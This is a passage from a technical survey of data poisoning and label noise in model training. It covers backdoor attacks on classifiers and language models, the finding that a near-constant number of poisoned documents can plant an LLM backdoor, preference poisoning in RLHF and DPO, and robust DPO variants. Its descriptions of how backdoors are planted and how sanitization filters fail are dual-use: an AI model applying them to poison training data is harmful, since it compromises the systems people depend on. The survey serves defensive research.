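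Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 then down-weights hard clean examples more than poisoned ones. A poisoned example whose label has reached a probability of 0.99 keeps 99% of its weight under plain cross-entropy, while a hard clean example at 0.3 keeps 43%. The gradient on the label's score is 70 times as large for the clean example as for the poisoned one under plain cross-entropy, but only 30 times as large under the robust loss. Trimming at this stage would drop the clean example and keep the poisoned one.

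Removing low-loss examples doesn't work either. The curves show average losses, and some poisoned examples keep a high loss. Li and colleagues note that several attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so the ones a filter misses may be enough. Later in training, many clean examples also have low losses, so the filter would remove them too.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore widens the gap before acting on it:

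1. In early training, minimise sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ for each example, where ℓ is its cross-entropy and γ is 0.5. Once an example's loss falls below 0.5, which corresponds to a label probability of about 0.61, training pushes the loss back up. Examples that the network learns very quickly still end up below the threshold.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest losses.
3. In later training, lower the loss on the remaining examples and raise it on the 1%.

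Most of the poisoned examples stay in the training set, but they share a trigger and a target label with the poisoned examples in the 1% set aside, so raising the loss on those few weakens the link between trigger and label for all of them. Li and colleagues report that, against ten attacks, the resulting networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on clean data, and that triggers produced the target label about as often as random guessing would. They also report that setting aside 1% worked when half of the data was poisoned.

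The method sets aside 1% of the data even when nothing is poisoned, and then trains against correct labels. It also assumes the attacker wants a strong backdoor. Two of the nine attacks slowed the fall in loss somewhat, though Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor that is hard to learn needs more poisoned data to work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses the same difference in learning speed, but lets a separate branch of the network learn the backdoor. This reduced attack success to nearly zero in most cases, but clean accuracy dropped for one attack once the poisoned share passed 30%, and for another once it passed 40%.

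### Poisoned data that looks ordinary

An owner can also remove unusual examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five rules for doing so. The rules score each example by one of the following:

- its distance from the average of its class
- its position along the line between the two class averages
- its loss under a model trained on all the data
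- its distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

The defender discards the highest-scoring examples in each class and trains a linear support vector machine on the rest. Earlier attacks failed against these rules because their designers had not taken defences into account. The three new attacks, which were designed with defences in mind, raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, using poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data.

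Rules that down-weight isolated or high-loss examples can fail against a coordinated group of planted examples. Planted points far from all genuine data can still be close to one another, and they need not have high losses.

These attackers know the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know. The researchers argue that it is prudent for a defender to assume this much knowledge, and the assumption makes their results a worst case. The researchers also allow poisoned examples that a person would recognise as strange, because they assume there is too much data for anyone to read.

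### Spare capacity

A backdoored model has to follow the ordinary rule on ordinary inputs and a different rule on triggered ones. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) use memorisation capacity to measure how much room a type of model has for such extra rules. This capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, each practically never occurring in genuine data, to which the model can assign any combination of labels while still labelling all genuine data correctly. Manoj and Blum show that it captures how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoor attacks, and that for some natural problems no attack of the kind they define can succeed.

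A spam filter that adds up word weights has spare capacity if some word never occurs in genuine mail, because the filter can give that word any weight without losing accuracy on genuine messages. If an attacker plants spam that contains the word and is labeled "legitimate", training can fit these messages by changing that one weight. Neither the training error nor the error on a clean test set then reveals the poisoning.

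The number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum's theorem requires depends on the model's flexibility and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data. An attack with enough poisoned examples can therefore succeed even when they make up a vanishingly small share of the data.

A smooth robust loss such as generalised cross-entropy would slow the growth of the trigger word's weight but not stop it, because no genuine message contains the word and so nothing pushes the weight the other way. A loss that ignores improbable labels entirely would stop the growth, but only if the filter learned to recognise ordinary spam before it learned the trigger, and Li and colleagues' networks learned the trigger first.

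Limiting a model's flexibility should reduce its spare capacity. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that strongly regularised models, which are heavily penalised for complexity, learned backdoors more slowly. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean data while keeping the attack ineffective. But Koh and colleagues warn that more regularisation can make a model more vulnerable to attacks on its overall accuracy.

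These findings are compatible because the attacks have different aims. A backdoor works only if the model fits the planted examples separately from the rest of the data. An attack on overall accuracy works better when the model can't fit them separately, because they then change its predictions on other inputs. Regularisation strong enough to prevent a backdoor may also prevent the model from learning rare but correct examples, which it must also fit separately.

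### A backdoor or an ordinary feature

A clean dataset can contain patterns that work like triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give the example of tennis balls in ImageNet. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier label the picture "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts of most known backdoor attacks in models trained on clean data.

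Khaddaj and colleagues also used a natural feature as a backdoor by adding hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. The labels stayed correct, but a hat in other pictures then made the classifier more likely to label them as cats. The altered dataset could have arisen by chance, since cats in hats are rare but do occur. A method that uses only the dataset cannot determine whether an attacker added the hats or they were in the original photographs, just as it can't determine which labels on the bank alerts are right.

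They conclude from this that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some defences assume that triggers are small, others that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the network's internal representations, and others that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature at k as g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is a model's average output on examples with the feature when its training set contains k such examples. An attacker wants g to rise quickly, so a trigger that isn't the strongest feature is less useful to the attacker than some pattern already in the data. Estimating g directly takes a lot of computation. For one demonstration on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000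 models on random halves of the data. A rare breed of dog can also be a strong feature, since one more photograph helps the model a lot. The method may therefore remove valuable examples if there is no backdoor or if the backdoor is weaker than such a feature.

### Counts instead of fractions

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could check, and larger models usually learn from more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share of the text, so it does not become harder as models grow.

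The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in total. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect by the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage.

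The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the tokens, the largest model would have needed over 5,000 documents. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model of 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

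This is a problem for guarantees that depend on the contamination rate ε. When ε is 0.00016%, for example, SEVER's bound on the clean-data gradient, of order σ√ε, is only about 0.0013σ. A model can meet this bound and still contain a fully working backdoor, because the trigger does not occur in clean data. A breakdown point of 50% does not rule out a backdoor either, because it too describes the fit to ordinary data.

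The poisoned fraction of the training data remains the natural measure for attacks on a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models, one with corrupted text and one without. They measured perplexity on clean text, not backdoors, and found that its relative rise was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned fraction.

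Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a mechanism to explain why backdoors need only a small fraction of poisoned data. In a simplified model with two classes, they calculate how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. For a linear classifier, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so cutting the fraction a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. For a model that can adapt a feature to the trigger, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), so the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. This does not fully explain how a constant number of poisoned examples could be enough. The fraction drops by a factor of about 22 from the smallest to the largest of Souly and colleagues' models, and the theory would still require a trigger about twice as strong.

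The figure of 250 is also specific to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden misuse of software tools in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share, but the number needed was several times higher than 250. In *ToxScreen* (2026), success varied without a clear pattern across behaviours and models of up to 70 billion parameters. One kind of backdoor had a success rate at or near 100% in the smallest models but only 2% to 15% in one 8-billion-parameter model.

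Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, more complex behaviours in pretraining, or whether a pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that pretraining backdoors survived clean later training, more strongly in larger models.

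Other forms of poisoning seem to behave differently. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted web discussions made models favour one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. One possible reason is that fine-tuning affects a general opinion directly, whereas clean data never contains a backdoor's trigger and so doesn't counteract the backdoor.

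### Poisoned preferences

Developers also train language models on human preferences, recorded as pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. An attacker can reverse some of the recorded preferences or add new pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies added pairs that teach the reward model to favour answers expressing a chosen sentiment about a chosen subject. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments that planted backdoors through RLHF data, and a benchmark that found it feasible to attack preference learning, including DPO.

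Reward models and DPO normally use cross-entropy on the difference between two answers' scores. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, training on the pair pushes that difference by 1 − p towards that choice. Reversing the record pushes it by p the other way, so one reversal always changes the push by 1. With generalised cross-entropy and q = 0.7, the change is 0.05 when p = 0.99 but 0.62 when p = 0.5, where the model scores both answers equally. A robust loss therefore protects much less against reversals when the two answers are close in quality.

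*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives bounds on how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs to steer RLHF or DPO towards a chosen behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) tested methods for finding the most damaging preference reversals on real data from Reddit. It used only 50 randomly chosen pairs and seven reversals, because one of the methods requires much more computation on larger sets. A test this small gives little evidence of how many reversals a full preference dataset could tolerate.

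### Defences and their costs

**Spectral filtering** works like SEVER but examines a network's internal representations instead of its gradients. Khaddaj and colleagues describe such filters as effective against many attacks, but an attacker who knows about them can keep poisoned examples from separating from clean ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested SEVER, a spectral filter and trimming against subpopulation attacks and found limitations in all three.

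Very small fractions of poisoned examples are also hard to detect because they add little to the variance. If they made up 0.00016% of the data, they would have to lie about 800 standard deviations from the mean to double the variance in their direction. Filtering within a suspicious group of examples would raise the poisoned share, but the owner has to know which group to examine.

Some filters come with a guarantee. *RPP* (2026) certifies that it will detect a poisoned example if the trigger exceeds a certain size. In its tests, attacks with smaller triggers mostly had low success rates at the same poisoning rate, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

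A method by Levine and Feizi guarantees that a prediction will not change if an attacker adds up to a certain number of training examples. It splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. If the content of each message alone determines its part, adding a poisoned message affects only one part and so at most one vote. An attacker who adds m messages can therefore move at most m votes from the leading class to the runner-up. The answer stays the same if the lead is more than 2m votes. With 1,000 parts and a vote of 800 to 200, adding up to 299 messages cannot change the answer.

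Each model, however, is trained on only a small part of the data. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the owner needs at least 501 parts, even if all the models give the same answer. If the 260 billion tokens used for Souly and colleagues' largest model were split this way, each part would contain about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, rather than 13 billion. Accuracy falls most on rare inputs. If only ten messages show how to classify some kind of mail, at most ten of the 1,000 models will have been trained on one. Khaddaj and colleagues make this objection, citing Feldman's work on rare examples, and conclude that the method can certify predictions against only a limited number of poisoned examples at competitive accuracy.

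The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that defences applied after training usually need access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that some defences for language models work only for classification, and that another requires the developer to know which behaviour the attacker has targeted.

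A dataset's owner can also restrict who may contribute data, record the source of each item, and check that it has not changed since someone approved it. Unlike a robust loss, these controls use information from outside the dataset, as expert-checked labels do. They are harder to apply to text and images from the open web. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

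Using only well-known sources would exclude much of the web and still leave room for poisoning, because many such sources accept contributions from strangers. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. Provenance records can't show whether a trusted contributor is honest, but they help a dataset's owner find and remove everything from one source after someone discovers an attack. A model already trained on the data may need retraining.

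## Unreliable data in language model fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model in two stages, first on examples of good answers and then on people's choices between answers. Both kinds of data contain errors even when nobody poisons them. Most proposed remedies take the losses described earlier and adapt them to preference pairs, where a label has only two possible values and one answer may be only slightly better than the other.

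### From choices to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer an annotator chose. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each answer a reward r and assumes that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The difference d = r_A − r_B is called the margin. Annotators who follow this model choose the better answer 73% of the time at a margin of 1 and 98% of the time at a margin of 4. Choosing the worse answer is therefore not always a mistake.

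RLHF looks for the language model π with the highest average reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model that the first stage produced. The best π gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the term that depends only on x cancels, and the language model's own margin is

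g = β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

DPO minimises −log σ(g), which is cross-entropy on the recorded choices. Training pushes each pair's margin g up with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p = σ(g) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice.

Training normally starts with π equal to π_ref. Every margin is then zero and every p is 0.5, so at the first step no loss can distinguish a wrong choice from a right one. All the methods below rely on margins the model has learned from the same unreliable pairs.

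### How many recorded choices are wrong

Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains about 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant, is a common test case. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that over 25% of its feedback is inconsistent, and studies that estimate 20% to 40% noise in preference datasets.

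Inconsistent choices are not necessarily wrong, though. Two annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model on a pair with a margin of 1 disagree 39% of the time, even if neither misreads anything.

Other estimates come from training results. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with their robust loss predicted held-out HH choices more accurately than models trained with DPO (66.2% against 63.6%), even when no labels had been deliberately flipped. They take this to suggest that the original labels contain errors, and cite an earlier finding that assuming a 10% flip rate improved results on the same dataset. This evidence is indirect, because changing the loss can improve results for other reasons.

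### Corrections for a known flip rate

Suppose a share c of the choices is reversed at random. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels by minimising

−(1 − c) log p − c log(1 − p)

The push on the margin becomes 1 − p − c, which reaches zero at p = 1 − c, so the model never becomes fully confident. But cDPO does not correct the flipped labels. If c is 20% and one answer is clearly better, plain DPO settles on a probability of 0.80 for that answer, the share of recorded labels that favour it. The smoothing in cDPO lowers this to 0.68.

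Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO (2024) applies the correction for known flip probabilities that Natarajan and colleagues introduced for classification:

[−(1 − c) log p + c log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2c)

The push is now 1 − p + c/(1 − 2c). The added constant cancels the average effect of the flips, so the expected push equals that of DPO on clean labels. However, the push never falls to zero. At c = 20%, it is still 0.34 for a pair with p = 0.99. A model that memorises the recorded choices can therefore lower this loss without limit.

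A third option is the exact likelihood of the recorded choice, (1 − c)p + c(1 − p), which is forward correction applied to pairs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of this likelihood. Unlike cDPO and rDPO, the exact version gives little weight to pairs whose recorded choice is very unlikely under the model. At c = 20%, a pair with p = 0.01 contributes a gradient of only 0.03 with respect to the logit of p.

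### Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO

Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, doesn't need a flip rate. Its loss is

−β′ log (average of p^(1/β′))

and its gradient multiplies each pair's DPO push by

p^(1/β′) / (average of p^(1/β′))

Although Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying DPO", it gives high-loss examples less weight, whereas the distributionally robust methods for small groups give them more. With the default β′ = 1, minimising the loss over the whole dataset is equivalent to maximising the average p, and so to minimising absolute error. Other values of β′ give generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/β′.

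Hölder-DPO, the method of Fujisawa and colleagues, starts from the Hölder divergence in its density power form. Its loss for one pair is

−(1 + γ) p^γ + γ p^(1+γ)

Differentiating gives a push of γ(1 + γ) p^γ (1 − p)². The table compares the pushes, leaving out Dr. DPO's division by the average because it is the same for every pair.

| Probability of the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO, c = 0.2 | rDPO, c = 0.2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
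|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.010 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.010 | 0.0006 |

At these default settings, both Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO are symmetric losses. For Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, the losses for the two possible choices are −3p² + 2p³ and the same expression with 1 − p in place of p, which sum to −1 for every p. The symmetric-loss theorem then implies that random flips at any rate below one half leave the best model unchanged. Both losses also share the drawback of absolute error, which is that a flexible model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1.

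Hölder-DPO has this property because it averages a correction over the recorded choices only, whereas the same correction in the density power divergence covers every possible outcome. Fujisawa and colleagues call this a coarse approximation and list it as a limitation. But the full correction would make the loss proper, and one wrong label on a clear pair would again cancel 99 correct ones.

### Does Dr. DPO redescend?

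Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of flipped pairs on Hölder-DPO is proportional to the average of p^γ times the ordinary DPO gradient. If the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded, this influence falls to zero as p, the probability of the recorded choice, approaches zero, so the method is redescending. They also claim that no earlier DPO variant, including Dr. DPO, has this property.

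The claim is right for DPO, cDPO and rDPO, whose pushes approach 1, 1 − c and (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) as p approaches zero, but it conflicts with Dr. DPO's formula. The numerator of Dr. DPO's weight, p^(1/β′), goes to zero, while the denominator stays well above zero because it is an average over the whole dataset, most of which the model fits. The weight therefore goes to zero too. If the average is 0.7 and β′ = 1, a pair with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 0.014 and a pair with p = 0.001 gets 0.0014.

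The discrepancy comes from the denominator, which starts in the proof as an average over the whole dataset but becomes an average over only the flipped pairs in the final formula. With only one flipped pair, the formula divides that pair's weight by itself, so the pair's influence isn't reduced. With the average that Wu and colleagues define, Dr. DPO is redescending by the definition Fujisawa and colleagues use.

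The claim has some merit when the average is over small batches. If a batch holds four pairs and 40% of all pairs are flipped, about 2.6% of batches contain only flipped pairs, and Dr. DPO can't down-weight every pair in such a batch. Hölder-DPO doesn't divide by this average, and with γ = 2 its push also falls faster, in proportion to p² instead of p.

Influence in the limit is a poor predictor of results. IPO, which replaces DPO's cross-entropy with a squared error on the margin, has unbounded influence, yet Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy was on average about 4% higher than DPO's in relative terms.

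Wu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH and reversed up to 40% of the choices at random. DPO's accuracy on held-out choices fell from 63.6% to 55.2%, rDPO's from 64.4% to 57.1% and Dr. DPO's from 66.2% to 58.8%. Dr. DPO kept a lead of two to four points over DPO, but lost nearly as much accuracy. Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Noise tolerance cannot explain why a win rate would rise with more noise, so these win rates seem to reflect something else as well, or to vary a lot by chance.

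### Finding the wrong choices

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped pairs and lists the pairs that are probably flipped. It assumes that the model can represent the true preferences exactly, and that the average of p^γ over flipped pairs, called the tail overlap, is close to zero when the model is near the truth. The size of the tail overlap depends on the margins. With γ = 2, a flipped pair has an overlap of 0.0003 at a true margin of 4, but 0.07 at a margin of 1 and 0.20 at a margin of 0.2.

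The estimate of the clean share is

(average of p) · (sum of p^γ) / (sum of p^(1+γ))

The formula is exactly right if the model gives every clean pair a probability of 1 and every flipped pair a probability of 0. It equals 1 only when all pairs have the same probability, so any spread in the probabilities counts as contamination. Suppose every label is correct, half of the pairs have p = 0.95, and the other half, which are nearly tied, have p = 0.55. With γ = 2, the formula implies that 12% of the labels are wrong.

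Fujisawa and colleagues first tested detection on film reviews. GPT-2 wrote several continuations of each review, and a sentiment classifier, whose scores served as the true rewards, ranked them. The researchers kept only pairs with a score difference above 0.1, which removed near-ties. With 10% or 20% of 10,000 training pairs flipped, the estimated rates were accurate. At 40% they depended on γ, as the next table shows. (The last column follows from the two before it.)

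| γ | Average reward of the model's texts | Estimated flip rate | Share of flagged pairs that were flipped | Share of flipped pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 (default) | 0.942 | 23.7% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 79% | 86% |

The default setting thus missed almost half of the flips, and an analyst who doesn't know the true rate can't tell that γ = 6 would have been better.

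Detection was almost perfect on a cleaned version of HH in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality ones. This test is easier, probably because a flipped pair marks a visibly weaker answer as the better one. On multilingual dialogues with 40% of the pairs flipped, Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 63.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64.7% with a 12-billion-parameter model. The corresponding rates were 60.6% and 62.0% for Dr. DPO, and 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO.

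On the HH dataset with no added flips, the method estimated that about 25% of the choices were wrong. This agrees with earlier reports, but HH contains many pairs whose responses are close in quality, which also raise the estimate. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rates of all the methods tested, and plain DPO on the reduced data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. The flagged pairs were therefore unhelpful by this measure, whether or not their labels were wrong.

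### What one annotation can reveal

Even a perfect model of people's preferences cannot identify every flip. Suppose that the true margin of a pair is d, that the annotator's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that the record of the choice is reversed with probability one half. The best rule is to call the record reversed whenever it favours the worse answer. Luo and colleagues show that this rule, and hence any rule, errs with probability

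1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Such an error occurs when an annotator really preferred the worse answer, or when a reversal made that preference look correct in the record.

Usually fewer than half of the records are reversed, so a record that favours the worse answer is less likely to be a reversal than it would be at a rate of one half. If 10% of records are reversed, the probability that such a record is reversed is 23% at a margin of 1 and 86% at a margin of 4. On close pairs, most records that favour the worse answer reflect ordinary disagreement.

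Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires margins somewhat above log n. For 20,000 pairs, log n is about 10, and at that margin annotators would choose the worse answer only once in 20,000 comparisons. If a fixed share of the pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of identifying every flipped label tends to zero as the dataset grows. Adding pairs does not help, because each has its own unknown label, but annotating the same pair repeatedly can.

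### Weights that can reverse a label

Luo and colleagues build a method called RW-DPO on this analysis. It gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded choice as

w p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2 the pair has no effect, and below 1/2 it pushes the model towards the answer the annotator rejected. The method estimates the weights together with the model, under a penalty on u = −log w that equals λu − u²/(2a) up to u = aλ and is constant after that. The initial slope λ keeps most weights at exactly 1, and the constant part keeps the penalty finite even when a pair's preference is fully reversed.

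Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit and then alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Divide each pair's margin by a robust estimate of the spread of all margins, and let p̃ be σ of the result.
2. Set w = 1 if p̃ is at least 1/2. Otherwise compute v = λ + (log w)/a from the old weight, replacing negative values with zero, and set w to v/(1 + v) · (1 − p̃)/(1 − 2p̃), or to 1 if this formula gives more than 1.
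3. Take DPO steps with the new weights, and repeat.

Two numbers, the cut and the saturation weight, determine λ and a. Weights start to fall when the standardised disagreement reaches the cut, and once a weight drops below the saturation weight, the next update sets it to zero. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, a pair whose standardised margin stays at −3 gets the weights 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24 and 0 in successive rounds. When the weight reaches 0, the method treats the label as reversed.

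**Consistency.** Luo and colleagues prove that the direction of the estimated preferences and the average weight converge to the truth even if a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof covers models in which the margin is a linear function of a fixed number of features. It also assumes that:

- every true weight is 0 or 1
- the strength of the true preferences grows faster than log n, and few pairs are near ties
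- the cut shrinks to zero as the data grow
- the initial DPO fit points in a direction that converges to the right one.

Preferences do not become stronger as a developer collects more pairs, so the second condition describes an idealised limit. The theorem also holds only for a fixed number of rounds, and its error bound grows with each round. The theorem does not show that further rounds improve the direction.

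The last condition matters most. Random flips make an ordinary fit less confident, but if the features are symmetrically distributed, they don't change its direction. Flips that depend on the features can shift the fit towards another rule, even if they are a minority. RW-DPO then gives more weight to the labels that agree with that rule.

One simulated test flipped labels only on pairs with margins of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and 0.8% of the clean ones. Trimmed logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well, with 94% and 0.4%. PLC-DPO, a competing method, flagged 99% of the flipped pairs but also 15% of the clean ones. It estimates from each pair's margin whether the label is right, reversed or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

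Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 preference pairs, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, where 50 means the answers were as good as those from DPO without added flips. cDPO and rDPO used the true flip rate.

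| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both maintained their win rates as the share of flipped labels increased. At 30% flipped labels, the difference between the two was much smaller than the variation between runs. cDPO did worse than no correction, which fits the fact that it smooths labels the noise has already smoothed.

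It is less clear why RW-DPO works here. It reduced the weights of only about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the clean ones, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were flipped. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over flipped and clean pairs alike and did just as well. Both also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any labels, so much of the gain seems to come from something other than identifying flipped pairs.

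The experiment didn't test label reversal either. Luo and colleagues set the cut to 0.85 and the saturation weight to 0.005 for the language model, and with these settings the update formula never takes a weight below 0.54. They describe this as a cautious response to uncertain flags and say that their theorems don't cover these settings.

### Preferences that annotators share

All the flips in these language model experiments were random, but real annotators may share a tendency, such as choosing the longer answer or the one that agrees with the user.

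Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators always choose the longer one. Then 20% of the labels are wrong, but a model that learns to choose the longer answer will match every label. A method that looks for labels contradicting the model will therefore find nothing to correct. The same problem arises if annotators prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is mistaken.

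If the tendency is weaker, most robust losses strengthen it. For example, suppose the shorter answer is better for some kind of question, but 70% of annotators choose the longer one. The table shows the probability that a flexible model would learn to assign to the longer answer being preferred.

| Method | Probability of preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 |
| cDPO, c = 0.2 | 0.62 |
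| rDPO, c = 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, and Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 1 |

Even the 0.70 has a large effect on what the model writes. It corresponds to a margin of 0.85, which DPO divides by β to get the change in log-odds between the two answers. With β = 0.1, the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one become nearly 5,000 times what they were under the reference model.

Luo and colleagues simulated systematic flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured how well methods handled them. The next table gives the average angle between the estimated and true preference directions, over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The direction alone determines which of two answers the model ranks higher.

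| Method | Random flips | Flips that depend on a feature |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.383 | 0.592 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.377 | 0.577 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 |
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |

Under systematic flips, RW-DPO had the smallest angle between estimated and true preferences of the robust methods, but it closed only about 6% of the gap in angle between DPO and training on correct labels. It reduced overall estimation error more, from 0.666 to 0.526, mostly by better estimating how strong the preferences are rather than what they favour.

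The pairs that Hölder-DPO removed from HH may reflect a consistent preference rather than noise. Fujisawa and colleagues found a pattern in the removed pairs they read. The prompts asked for help with something illegal or unethical, such as hiding a camera in someone's room, and both answers gave some help. The annotators had rejected the slightly more informative answer. The researchers count this as a flipped label because that answer is more helpful. But HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and an annotator who wanted to avoid harm would have made the same choice on purpose. Removing such pairs could improve a helpfulness score while discarding evidence about safety.

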